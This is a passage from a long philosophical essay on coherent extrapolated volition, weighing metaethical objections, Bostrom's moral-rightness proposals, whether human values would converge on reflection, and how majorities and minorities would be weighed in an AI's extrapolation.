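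Holding the standard fixed when the speaker's brain changes doesn't answer the objection. It lets Ruth say that the forests would be bad even if everyone, including her, liked them, but it doesn't make Omar's word "good" refer to her standard. The comparison with apples doesn't help either, because people who count apples all compute the same function, and it is much less obvious that people who make moral judgments do.

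Arbital grants that humans probably don't all embody the same implicit moral question. Whether their standards would agree closely after reflection is a question of fact. If they would, the objection is much weaker, because Ruth and Omar would be asking the same thing. If they wouldn't, the two still have reasons to argue. They want different things done with a million planets, and since neither knows his or her own standard completely, an argument may show Omar that the forests are bad by his own standard. But the theory still can't guarantee that one of them is mistaken.

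Ruth has a similar problem with her own past. Suppose she used to approve of zoos and now says she was wrong. If she changed her mind because she learned how the animals live, her earlier self would probably have reached the same conclusion after extrapolation, so she really was wrong. If her tastes merely drifted, what she said then may have been true by her standard at the time. People often can't tell which has happened to them.

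Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's theory of rightness can still criticize CEV, because "right" in that theory refers to one person's extrapolated volition rather than everyone's, and the two can differ. Yudkowsky can therefore deny that CEV has moral authority, as he did in 2004, without contradicting his own metaethics.

### Why correct what people want?

Any theory that bases goodness on what people want has to specify whether it uses their actual wants or improved ones. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, gives a reason to use improved ones. If an act is wrong for a person whenever he disapproves of it, he can never be mistaken about morality, so he has nothing to learn and no reason to reflect.

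Roderick Firth had worked out a detailed theory of this kind in 1952. On his view, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The ideal observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no personal stake and no particular passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth drew these traits from the methods people already consider reasonable for settling moral questions. For example, we distrust a judge who hasn't heard the evidence or who stands to gain from the verdict. Unlike Ruth's extrapolated self, the ideal observer isn't based on any particular person, so Ruth and Omar would mean the same thing by "right". They would get a single answer only if all ideal observers reacted alike.

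David Enoch challenged this family of theories in a 2005 article, "Why Idealize?". Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the challenge with Enoch's example of a watch. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to keep the battery charged, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the watch's reading determined the time, there would be no reason to care about the battery, since any reading would be correct. Similarly, if Ruth's wanting something makes it good, it is hard to see what her uncorrected wants could get wrong. Someone who insists on correcting them seems to think they are supposed to track something else.

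Enoch considered other reasons for correcting desires, such as that theories based on corrected desires give more plausible verdicts. He answered that someone could construct many theories that give the right verdicts, so a theory needs something more in its favor. Another reason is that people already trust their desires more when they form them while well informed. Enoch replied that they do so because they implicitly believe in independent values, which information helps them see. He concluded that theories based on desire give absurd results if they count actual desires, and have no good reason to count only corrected ones unless something other than desire determines what is good.

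This matters for Ruth's sentence because each clause in the definition of CEV corrects what people want. If Enoch is right, someone who trusts CEV because of these corrections is treating it like a watch, which can be wrong because the time doesn't depend on it. Enoch's argument suggests that defenders of extrapolation may be relying on stance-independent values without noticing, though it doesn't prove that such values exist.

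Sobel thinks that people who base value on desire can justify the correction in their own terms. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. If she had an accurate idea of the real marriage, her desire would respond to that marriage instead. The correction aims to get right what the marriage would be like, not whether it would be good. Sobel compares this to a careful test of someone's favorite ice cream. The testers can make him clean his palate between flavors and vary the tasting order without having any opinion about which flavor ought to win.

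Enoch also argues that such theories should count actual desires by default, because their appeal lies in connecting a person's good to the person as she is. Sobel replies that nobody feels alienated from butter pecan ice cream just because she hasn't yet discovered she likes it. Travelers who ask local people to recommend restaurants don't regard the resulting desires as foreign to them. The reply works well when the person can taste the ice cream, but it is less reassuring if the AI tells Ruth that she would welcome the forests after thinking for ten thousand years in ways it can't now explain to her.

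Sobel's argument supports the clause in CEV about knowing more, and it fits Fred's two boxes exactly. It gives less support to the other clauses. Becoming more like the person she wishes she were wouldn't by itself give Ruth a more accurate idea of the forests. Growing up further together with other people would help only if they taught her something. Sobel also confines his defense to what is good for the person who has the desire, although he thinks the defense extends to reasons for action. The forests mostly affect animals, whose desires CEV doesn't extrapolate.

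A person can also know only so much about her options. Sobel pointed out in earlier work that nobody can know from experience what each of several possible first kisses would be like, because after one of them she is no longer someone who has never kissed anyone. The same could be true of whole lives, since living one may leave a person unable to appreciate another as she otherwise would have.

Sharon Street's work suggests a different answer to Enoch. She is a constructivist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that an idealized process of deliberation, choice or agreement in some sense determines what we ought to do. On Street's 2008 definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for a person to do something if the judgment that it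 is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons.

On this view, being open to correction is part of making a judgment. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* illustrates this with an example adapted from Street. A woman judges that she must get to Rome immediately, but she doesn't realize that she can get there only by plane. In judging that she must get there, she already accepts that she has reason to take the necessary means, whatever they are. So by her own standards she has a reason to take the plane, even though she doesn't know it. The basis for correcting her is another of her own judgments, not an independent value.

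This answer covers a part of CEV that Sobel's leaves out. Fred's hope of becoming someone who hates nobody gives him his own standard for criticizing his plan to kill Steve. But the correction can only be as good as the judgments Fred already has. On Street's view, a perfectly consistent sadist would seem to have reason to torture people.

Some people's judgments also conflict with nothing to settle which should win. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a woman at a café who judges both that she ought to have the soup rather than the salad and that she ought to have the salad rather than the soup. On Street's view, someone who holds two plainly contradictory judgments hasn't really made either, so the woman seems to have no reason to choose either dish, even though both would make a decent lunch. Street can resolve other conflicts by asking which judgment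 a person holds more deeply. For example, someone who craves a bowl of chili but is allergic to the nuts in it probably cares far more about staying alive. That method doesn't help with the soup and the salad, or with two equally deep convictions, and an AI extrapolating all of humanity would surely come across conflicts of that second kind.

Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, argues that Street's theory needs substantive assumptions about what people have reason to do, and that it is really a kind of relativism. If it is, Ruth and Omar can again both be right.

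The dispute over "Why Idealize?" remains open. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey argues that desire-based theories do require idealization, but not in the way most of their defenders suppose. Joe Carlsmith had long treated the idealized version as roughly his best guess about ethics, but in *On the limits of idealized values* he doubts that it can provide a privileged and authoritative standard, partly because it may be circular or give no determinate answer.

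Enoch did allow an exception that seems to cover Yudkowsky. He conceded that a theory is in a better position to justify correcting people's desires if it admits that our ordinary idea of value is confused and proposes a replacement that preserves as much of that idea as possible. Arbital describes its own project in much the same way, as a rescue of our confused sense of rightness that keeps the possibility of moral error and the intuitive verdict on the pill. The watch example is therefore a weaker objection to Yudkowsky than to someone who claims to be describing what people have always meant. But if two ways of extrapolating Ruth preserve ordinary morality equally well and disagree about the forests, Yudkowsky can't say that one of them is closer to an independent moral truth.

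### Telling an AI to do what is right

Someone who thinks CEV could be bad might prefer to tell the AI to do whatever is morally right, and to use its superior intelligence to find out what that is. Nick Bostrom considered this proposal, which he called "moral rightness", in chapter 13 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If wild animals matter morally, such an AI would protect them even if no extrapolated human cared about them.

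Doing what is morally right may require more than people are willing to give. If the right act is the one that produces the most pleasure, an AI told to do what is right might take humans apart and use their matter to make something that feels pleasure more efficiently. Under Bostrom's milder proposal, moral permissibility, the AI would choose the morally permissible act that humanity's CEV would prefer. It would not create the forests if that were wrong, but would otherwise let people have them. This helps only if morality permits something less than the best. Under a strict form of utilitarianism it does not, so an AI told to do what is permissible would act the same as one told to do what is right.

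Both instructions have a drawback if moral realism is false. An AI that is looking for the morally right act might find that there isn't one, and either do nothing or do something its programmers never intended. Bostrom suggested that it could fall back on CEV. For the instruction about permissibility, he proposed that the AI shut itself down if realism is false or if the instruction has no clear meaning. Shutting down would keep that AI from causing a disaster, but people would lose whatever good it would have done.

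To see how large this loss could be, suppose Ruth values a world in which the AI shuts down at 0. If realism is true, she values moral permissibility at 0.9 and CEV at 0.5. If realism is false, she values CEV at 0.7, and an AI following moral permissibility shuts down. If p is the probability she gives to realism, permissibility is worth 0.9p and CEV is worth 0.5p + 0.7(1 − p), so she should prefer permissibility only if p is more than about 0.64. If the AI instead falls back on CEV when realism is false, permissibility is worth 0.9p + 0.7(1 − p), which is more than CEV is worth unless p is 0. But she would then be trusting the AI to decide correctly whether realism is true, and she probably couldn't check its answer.

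An AI told to do what is right also needs an account of what "right" means. If "right" refers to the speaker's reflective standard, the AI should extrapolate whoever gave the instruction, and everyone else would have to live with that person's values. If it refers to what humanity would want on reflection, the instruction amounts to CEV. If the word only expresses approval, the programmers have expressed approval without giving the AI a goal. Arbital makes the related point that programmers have to give the AI a question it can compute and can't just give it the word "right".

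In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Anthropic explains there that by "good" and "ethical" it means "whatever these words normally mean", with whatever status the correct metaethics gives them. It allows that ethics may be objective, may depend on people's attitudes or may be partly confused, and it thinks Claude can try to be good without first settling the question, as people do. This approach is reasonable for a system that learned how people use moral words from vast amounts of human writing, and that Anthropic can retrain if it dislikes the results. It would be harder to rely on if an AI were about to fill a million planets with suffering animals and had to decide whether creating them was wrong or merely something Ruth disliked.

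## Whether reflection would bring people's wishes together, and to something good

Coherent extrapolated volition achieves something only if people's extrapolated wishes agree, and it achieves something good only if they agree on the right things. These are separate claims. Reflection could lead all of humanity into the same mistake, or it could improve everyone's values and leave them as varied as they are now. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the outcome met a stance-independent standard, unless the best explanation of the agreement was that everyone had found the truth. People tend to confuse the two claims because those who expect humanity to end up agreeing usually expect it to agree with them. In his story about al-Qaeda, Yudkowsky imagines the programmers urging him to extrapolate people far past their muddled objections, because they assume everyone will eventually accept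 Islam.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, adds the condition that people must want to do whatever is best, even if it differs from what they now believe is best. Someone who helps the poor because she thinks it best may not meet this condition, since she might carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Forethought suspects that few people today care much about finding out what is best, and that many would see their idealized selves as undesirable and alien. This is a serious problem if people have to choose whether to follow their AI advisers. It is less serious for CEV, which acts on what people would want after reflecting, whether or not they actually reflect. But CEV also extrapolates people in the way they wish it to, and a believer may wish for an extrapolation that never questions his faith. If the AI respects that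 wish, believers in two different faiths could reflect forever and still disagree.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to think that people's extrapolated wishes might agree. Some disagreements rest on different guesses about facts and would end if people knew more. Others persist because somebody has solved a problem badly and would see a better solution after more thought. Some might also end if people lost the impulses they wish they didn't have. Forethought accepts that many moral disputes rest on disagreements about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect it to affect society differently.

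Yudkowsky also thought that when groups hate each other, as Israelis and Palestinians do, or Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, their wishes cancel out. When people love everyone, as Gandhi and Martin Luther King did, he thought their wishes reinforce each other, like the photons in a laser.

Hatreds cancel only when they are mutual and about equally strong in total. In a hypothetical town with two hostile groups of 50 people each, every wish to harm one group is matched by an equal wish to protect it, so a few people who wish everyone well can decide the outcome. If the groups have 90 and 10 members, many more people want to harm the smaller group than want to protect it. The ten might still block the harm if opposition counts for more than support.

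The philosopher Michael Smith made a more ambitious case for agreement in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his account, people have a reason to do something if they would want themselves to do it were they fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes making her desires coherent and unified. Smith thought that when we talk about reasons, we mean reasons for anybody in the same circumstances. So a claim that there is a reason to do something implies that all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. If they wouldn't all want the same thing, there are no such reasons, and ordinary moral talk assumes something false.

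Smith's analysis shows what follows if rational people don't converge, but it doesn't show that they would converge. His evidence for convergence is that moral argument has already produced a good deal of agreement on matters that once divided people, such as slavery. He attributed some persistent disputes to one side or the other deferring to an authority instead of thinking the question through.

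A defender of CEV who shares Yudkowsky's metaethics can't use this argument, because Yudkowsky's paperclip-making AI can reason flawlessly too. If reason alone doesn't bring minds together, agreement would have to come from something about humans, and the obvious candidate is the kind of brain nearly all of them share. Yudkowsky called it quite unlikely that everyone would arrive at one grand moral theory. He also allowed that different reasonable starting points for the extrapolation might settle on different final procedures, each the best by its own criterion. His response was "Whatever", so long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. He relied more on the claim that reflection leads to something good than on the claim that it leads everyone to the same place.

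### The same arguments in a different order

In 2008 a commenter named Marcello, responding to Yudkowsky's essays on metaethics, objected that extrapolation might have no single end point even for one person. Ruth's opinions could depend on the order in which she heard the arguments and on her mood at the time, because both affect which arguments she comes to trust. Once she trusts an argument, she uses it to judge the next one. A trivial difference early on could therefore grow into a large one, as with the Ruth who becomes a pacifist because she read her history first.

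The order in which cases are presented affects the judgments of people who reason about morality for a living. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented pairs of imaginary cases in different orders to several hundred professional philosophers, along with other academics and people outside universities. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In one case, the person can divert it onto a track where it will kill one, and in the other, the person can push a man into its path. People who consider the push first are more likely to condemn the diversion too. Order affected the philosophers about as much as everyone else, and it influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards. In a second study, published in 2015, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the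 issue, or when the experimenters made people pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case.

The effect on principles is more troubling for extrapolation, because a principle that someone adopts because of the order in which they happened to consider cases can shape many later judgments. Still, the participants were answering brief puzzles and couldn't see how they would have answered in the other order. An AI could extrapolate Ruth through every order and show each of the resulting Ruths what the others concluded. If they all agreed that order shouldn't matter, they would have reason to give up any convictions that depended on it. They might then have too few left to settle the question.

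The standard answer to Marcello is that the AI should act where the possible Ruths agree and hold back where they don't. A bolder answer is that a good result doesn't have to be unique. A thousand copies of one thoughtful person might live comfortably together and discuss what the AI should do until a large majority favored a plan. If they did this again, they might choose a different plan. Someone who trusts this person could be glad of any plan the copies were likely to choose. Chance would have affected the choice, but that wouldn't make the result as bad as an AI turning the world into paperclips.

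That answer is persuasive if all the likely end points are good, but it doesn't help us decide how far the extrapolation should go. People's wishes might move in a steady direction for the first thousand years of thought and diverge after that. Yudkowsky was willing to let the AI vary how far it extrapolated, and try two orders of evaluation, to find a version in which people's wishes cohere. He wanted the search to be small and to stop at the first adequate result. But people may not be wisest at the point where they agree most, since they may agree because they are all following the same fashion.

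### Growing up together

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argued in *Morality is Scary* (2021) that most people's moral views come from competition for status far more than from reflection, and that people who write about aligning AI overlook this because they and their friends are unusually reflective. If he is right, an AI that extrapolated how people would grow up together might extrapolate the competition for status as well as the moral arguments. The design lets people leave out social influences they don't think worth following, but people who have won respect through a moral cause seldom see that respect as the reason they believe in it, so they might not leave out its influence.

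Social pressure can also produce agreement that looks sincere. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy for much of the nineteenth century while the federal government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, said he had received a revelation that the church should end the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely in most cases. Someone who knew only their opinions before and after might think they had come to agree through reflection.

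Experiments with citizens suggest that discussion can bring people together or push them apart, depending on who takes part. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, organizers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issues in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In one such poll, America in One Room, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing five national issues. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin and his colleagues compared these voters with a control group that answered the same questions without deliberating. The voters who deliberated moved closer together on policy and became much less hostile toward the other party.

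An experiment in Colorado in 2005 had the opposite result. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie put about 60 people into ten small groups, each drawn entirely from either liberal Boulder or conservative Colorado Springs. The groups discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Most people came out with more extreme opinions, and the views of participants from the two cities ended up further apart.

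Both experiments are very different from CEV. They lasted hours or days and didn't make the participants more intelligent. Their questions also mixed facts with values, so people who changed their minds about climate policy might only have learned something about the climate. Neither experiment could show whether people had moved toward better answers. But they do show that the AI has to model who talks to whom, under what rules, and with what information, which the phrase "grown up farther together" leaves open. If the AI models something like Fishkin's moderated groups, it may find agreement that it would not have found by modeling people who choose their own company, as they do now.

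### Where ordinary agreement runs out

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought doubts that this shows they share most of their values, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. A person who thinks that only pleasure matters and a person who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. But if they had the power to perfect a life, they would create very different lives. The life with the most pleasure might be an unbroken state of bliss in which the person has no preferences left to satisfy.

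Scott Alexander used a commuter railway map to make the same point in *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018), which Carlsmith quotes at length. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, in the San Francisco Bay Area, a passenger can board any train because all the lines share a route. Further on, the red line goes to Richmond and the green line to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Moral theories likewise agree about familiar cases, because people built them to fit the same intuitions about stealing and charity. Alexander suggests that utilitarianism, taken to its extreme, would have us fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have us spend all our time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise.

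Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten meters in any direction are still close together, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If reflection works the same way, people may agree today only because nobody has reflected very much.

This comparison leaves out the effect of even a weak pull toward a common point. Suppose two people start at the same point on a line, and each takes steps of length 1 to the left or right at random. After 100 steps they will typically be about 14 apart, and after 10,000 steps about 141. But if each also drifts 1 per cent of the way back toward a common point before every step, the typical distance between them levels off at about 10, however long they walk. So the length of the walk matters much less than whether anything pulls the walkers together.

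The reason people's wishes might converge depends on metaethics. If there are moral facts that reflective people can detect, people might converge by detecting them. Forethought thinks convergence is more likely on that view, but warns that the truth could seem so strange to most people that they avoid learning it, or learn it and don't care. If there are no such facts, convergence has to come from preferences that humans share, and Forethought considers these far too weak to settle the details.

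Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what size and type of brain produces it most efficiently. People who also value other things have to decide how to trade their values off against each other. They also have to choose how to reflect, for instance how much weight to give a strong intuition against a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from their present views. A comment in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a discussion of Carlsmith's work, adds that somebody has to make choices of this kind before there are any values to extrapolate. Because human values aren't written in the brain as code, anyone who wants to read them off has to decide, for example, what to do when a person says different things at different times.

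Forethought considers three possibilities: hardly any minds converge on the good, humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or minds of many kinds converge. It finds the second the least likely, although many people believe it, and this conclusion is awkward for CEV. Anything strong enough to bring all humans to exactly the same answer would probably be a feature of the world, such as the force of the arguments, and would affect other minds too.

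If hardly anyone converges, CEV will find little to act on. If nearly every mind converges, it matters little whose wishes the AI extrapolates, except for fairness. Extrapolating humanity's wishes in particular matters most when some minds converge and others don't, which Forethought thinks is the least likely case. This argument is strong against someone who expects humans to agree on the best possible future, but much weaker against someone who wants them to agree only that there should be no plagues.

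### Carlsmith's deeper atheism

If people's values would still differ after reflection, it matters how bad one person's ideal world would look to another. Joe Carlsmith takes up this question in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), starting from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. On this view, a future could lose nearly all its worth if a powerful AI's goals left out a single part of what humans care about. For example, an AI with no notion of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever.

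The general argument for fragility starts with two sets of values that differ slightly. They may agree closely about the situations people ordinarily meet, but a powerful optimizer searches a far larger range of possibilities for the one that scores highest by its own values. In that larger range, scores on the two sets may be uncorrelated, so a top score on one is no evidence of a high score on the other. By the other set of values, the world the optimizer chooses is then like one picked at random, which is probably worthless because most ways of arranging matter are.

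Carlsmith observes that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. If it counts against an AI whose values are slightly wrong, it should also count against another human whose values are slightly different. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with pleasant illusions in place of contact with reality, both of which Yudkowsky counts as ruining the future. Classical utilitarians and people who care only about reducing suffering often share a style of thinking and even blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the others might prefer it empty. Even classical utilitarians might split over slightly different kinds of perfect pleasure.

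One could avoid this conclusion by assuming that all these people would agree on reflection, which Carlsmith calls "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without that assumption, a person who doesn't trust AIs with the future because their values differ from his shouldn't trust other people either. He shouldn't even trust himself next year, since a book or a love affair might have changed his values slightly by then. The "deeper atheism" of the title is this lack of faith in every mind except one's own at this moment.

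Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclips, and says anyone who relies on the argument has to explain when and why the two sets of values diverge. The answer depends on how value is spread over the possible worlds. Suppose Ruth and Omar each score a million possible worlds, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the scores have a correlation of 0.9. Omar's favorite world will then typically rank within Ruth's top few dozen, so she has little to fear if he gets his way. But if Ruth ultimately values one exact kind of bliss and Omar values another, they could agree about every policy now under discussion and his favorite world would still contain nothing she wants.

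Commenters on the essay disagreed about how much of this applies to ordinary life. In *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one argues that if every mind with different values were a threat, population growth would be bad for each of us, yet life probably wouldn't be better with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. Another replies that people in ordinary circumstances share many concerns, such as keeping the oxygen in the atmosphere, and also care about one another. On this reading, Carlsmith is worried about what Omar would do as dictator of the universe.

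Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to give civilization emergency first aid and leave the rest to them. It was not supposed to make anyone dictator, and it needn't look for the best possible world. He expected more agreement on a measure the more obviously necessary it was, so an AI that stopped at first aid would act only where people's wishes agree. However, he also wanted the procedure to let humanity choose what replaces it, and the replacement may have to decide what to do with the galaxies.

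### Whether history points the right way

People who expect reflection to have good results often cite history. Most societies have given up slavery, and many have extended rights to women and to minorities they once persecuted. If these changes came from people learning and thinking more, more of both should bring further improvement.

Forethought gives several reasons for caution. We judge past changes in opinion by the opinions we ended up with, so history would look like progress to us wherever it had led. The changes may also have had little to do with moral insight. Liberal values might have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialize early and win wars, or because such values help a modern economy grow. If they help only while human labor is valuable, they may not last once it loses its value.

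It isn't clear that values around the world are converging. The World Values Survey shows that as societies grow richer, they tend to become more secular and care more about self-expression. But in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analyzed surveys from 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022 and found that national values had grown further apart overall. They diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, though neighboring countries became more alike. Living through forty years of economic growth and politics is much less than knowing all the facts and thinking everything through, but the findings do show that more education and more contact with foreigners don't reliably bring people's values together.

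Some of the improvement also came about because oppressed people protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Other victims can't do this, including chickens (humans kill about 200 million a day), people who don't exist yet, and digital minds designed to enjoy their servitude. Under total utilitarianism, which aims at the largest sum of well-being, even the move to smaller families may have been an enormous loss. Forethought calculates that the United States would now have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman.

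Extrapolation might do better than history here, since a person who knew everything the AI knows would know exactly what a chicken feels. That knowledge would probably move many people who have never thought much about chickens. Whether it would move nearly everyone depends on how many people care about suffering once they can't avoid seeing it.

### Advisers who know too much

As someone learns more, she may become less like the person whose wishes she is supposed to reveal. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), raised this problem for theories on which a person's good is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. CEV relies on much the same kind of adviser, a better-informed version of the person, though Sobel and Rosati weren't writing about AI.

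Ruth's fully informed self has to know what each life open to her would be like to live before she can compare them. She could try them one after another, but each would change how she experienced the next, as a first kiss changes how later ones feel. Sobel considered letting her forget each life before she began another, then giving her all the memories back at once. It is hard to say what she would be like afterward, or why we should trust her judgment after such a shock.

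She may also come to despise Ruth's actual life. People sometimes say that they would rather die than go on living with severe brain damage. Sobel pointed out that a fully informed adviser might see her ordinary self the same way, and so prefer that self to die. It would be strange to conclude that Ruth is better off dead. We seem to learn from the adviser's preference how much she has changed, but very little about whether Ruth's life is going well.

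Rosati's objection is about authority. What a person can appreciate depends on her character. A timid person can't fully grasp what an explorer enjoys without becoming less timid, and a skeptic can't know what faith is like without temporarily giving up her skepticism. An adviser who could appreciate every possible life would have to give up many of the traits that make Ruth who she is. Ruth could then reasonably ask why that adviser's wishes should count as hers.

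These objections are strongest against Arbital's short definition of CEV, in which people know everything the AI knows. The natural reply is to limit the improvement to changes the person could reach and still recognize as her own. Her adviser would then be a Ruth who had corrected her factual mistakes, thought for a long time, and changed her character only in ways she approved of at each step. This Ruth would remember what her old life was like and would have no obvious reason to wish her earlier self dead. Yudkowsky's idea of distance serves a similar purpose, because it makes the AI slower to act on wishes the present person couldn't understand.

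An adviser who stays close to Ruth will keep more of what separates her from Omar, along with some of her errors, including any that she could discover only by becoming a very different person. If disagreements fade only after people have changed a great deal, the AI may not be able to have advisers who agree with one another and whom people would still recognize. Yudkowsky's preference for medium distance assumes that there is a point at which people agree on enough and are still themselves. Nobody has shown that there is one, though for measures as basic as preventing plagues it may not be far from where people are now.

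### Getting by without full agreement

People who will never share the same values might still agree on how to divide the future between them. Forethought thinks this is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if such futures are rare. For example, most people might be satisfied with a happy, free society throughout the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much well-being in the universe as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy, both would get nearly everything they want.

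People with different values can sometimes share resources. Those who value only bliss and those who value mainly wisdom could create beings who are both blissful and wise. But similar values can make trade harder. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, nothing they build will satisfy both. If ten equally powerful groups each want the whole universe for a different, specific purpose, each can expect about a tenth of what it wants.

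Enormous wealth might help, because most people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their wish to do good, so a rich enough person should have plenty to spare for others. Forethought finds this partly persuasive but notes that today's billionaires don't behave that way. They own about $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away about $50 billion a year. Some selfish wants, such as wanting more galaxies than a rival, also have no limit.

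Threats could undo the benefits of trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. If people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good in the future, especially on views that weigh suffering more heavily than happiness. Forethought says it hasn't studied this problem in depth. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might well converge on a ban on such threats, since almost everyone has something to lose from them, but Forethought isn't sure that all sides would accept a system that could enforce the ban.

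In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade later persuaded him to raise the figure to nearly 10 per cent, and he lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after further analysis. These figures are his judgments about the future in general, with or without CEV.

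One obstacle that Forethought worries about is that a small group might take power and leave the best moral views unrepresented. CEV would remove that obstacle, because the AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, including those based on a view that only one person in a million holds. But the people who hold such a view would have no galaxies to trade with unless everyone else's extrapolated wishes included giving them some, and an AI that acts only on strong agreement might do nothing for them.

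## If most people turn out selfish or cruel

If most people's extrapolated wishes agreed on something cruel, the result would be much worse than a minority losing its hopes for distant galaxies, since that minority may still live well. In 2004, Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people are kind, care about kindness, or would come to care about it after extrapolation. Those people might account for all the famous acts of kindness that people like to retell, even if the majority were, in his word, bastards.

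Selfishness would stop the majority from voting to send themselves to hell, but they might approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power use it however he likes, including to create innocent minds and torture them. The rule would pass because it harms no voter and only the 20 per cent who care about fairness would object. The majority might also rewrite the procedure to extrapolate only themselves, or make sure the other 20 per cent grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility".

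Yudkowsky still wouldn't add a rule to guard against a selfish or cruel majority. A rule would complicate the design, give the programmers another chance to make a mistake, and might forbid something that made more sense than they realized. He thought that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that people's extrapolated wishes would put a bill of rights into whatever replaced the first procedure. That wouldn't help in this scenario, because the selfish majority would decide what the bill contained.

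### If nine people in ten would keep slaves

Arbital describes a harsher case from the point of view of the people who sponsor and build the AI. In this scenario, 90 per cent of humanity, but none of the sponsors, would endorse a world in which they have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. Any reasonable extrapolation gives this result, so a faulty method isn't the cause. The sponsors' extrapolated selves still object, even after allowing for their wish to be fair to everyone else.

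The sponsors could keep control of the AI for themselves. Arbital lists four reasons they might have for sharing it, and argues that the scenario could defeat all of them:

- Sharing control is fair to the other 90 per cent, but it is unfair to the artificial people whom they would hurt.
- The sponsors may owe something to people who supported the project or allowed it to go ahead, but the scenario assumes that the 90 per cent did neither.
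- The sponsors might defer to a process with better judgment than theirs, but by their own extrapolated standards this process has worse judgment.
- They might trust CEV to protect a minority that feels strongly, but the majority gains so much that its wishes outweigh even a strong objection.

The assumption about support is the least realistic. Anyone building a superintelligence needs chips, electricity and a government that doesn't interfere, so many of the 90 per cent would probably have helped in some way. The sponsors would then have to either let those people down or let the artificial people suffer. Arbital suggests giving the contributors' extrapolated wishes a veto, with a fallback if the veto is used.

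### How strongly the minority must object

The simplest formula for weighing the strength of people's wishes together with their number multiplies the two, though neither Yudkowsky nor Arbital gives a formula. Suppose a share m of humanity opposes a proposal with strength s, and everyone else favors it with strength t. The minority prevails if ms is greater than (1 − m)t, which is the same as s/t being greater than (1 − m)/m. To prevail, a minority of 20 per cent must care more than 4 times as much as the majority, a minority of 10 per cent more than 9 times, and a minority of 1 per cent more than 99 times.

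By this formula, the rule in Yudkowsky's story might not pass. Someone who doesn't want to torture anybody gains very little from being allowed to. If 80 people out of 100 favor the rule with strength 1 and the other 20 oppose it with strength 5, the opponents win by 100 to 80. Arbital uses similar reasoning to reassure people who care about animals. Few people would get much out of hurting animals once a superintelligence could give them whatever else they wanted, so a small group that felt strongly should be able to protect the animals.

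Arbital stipulates that the majority's gain is large, because otherwise a minority with strong feelings could outweigh a majority that hardly cared. Each member of the 90 per cent would become a "God-Emperor", with absolute power over the people he created. If each of them wants this with strength 10, each of the remaining 10 per cent must object with a strength of more than 90 to outweigh them.

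The formula assumes that the AI can measure different people's feelings on the same scale. It also assumes that everyone on the same side feels equally strongly, which could be badly misleading. Suppose that 10 of the 80 people who favor the rule want it with strength 10, because they intend to use it, while the other 70 want it with strength 0.1. The 10 enthusiasts then contribute 100 of the total of 107. To outweigh this, the 20 opponents need an average strength of more than 5.35, even though very few people want to torture anyone.

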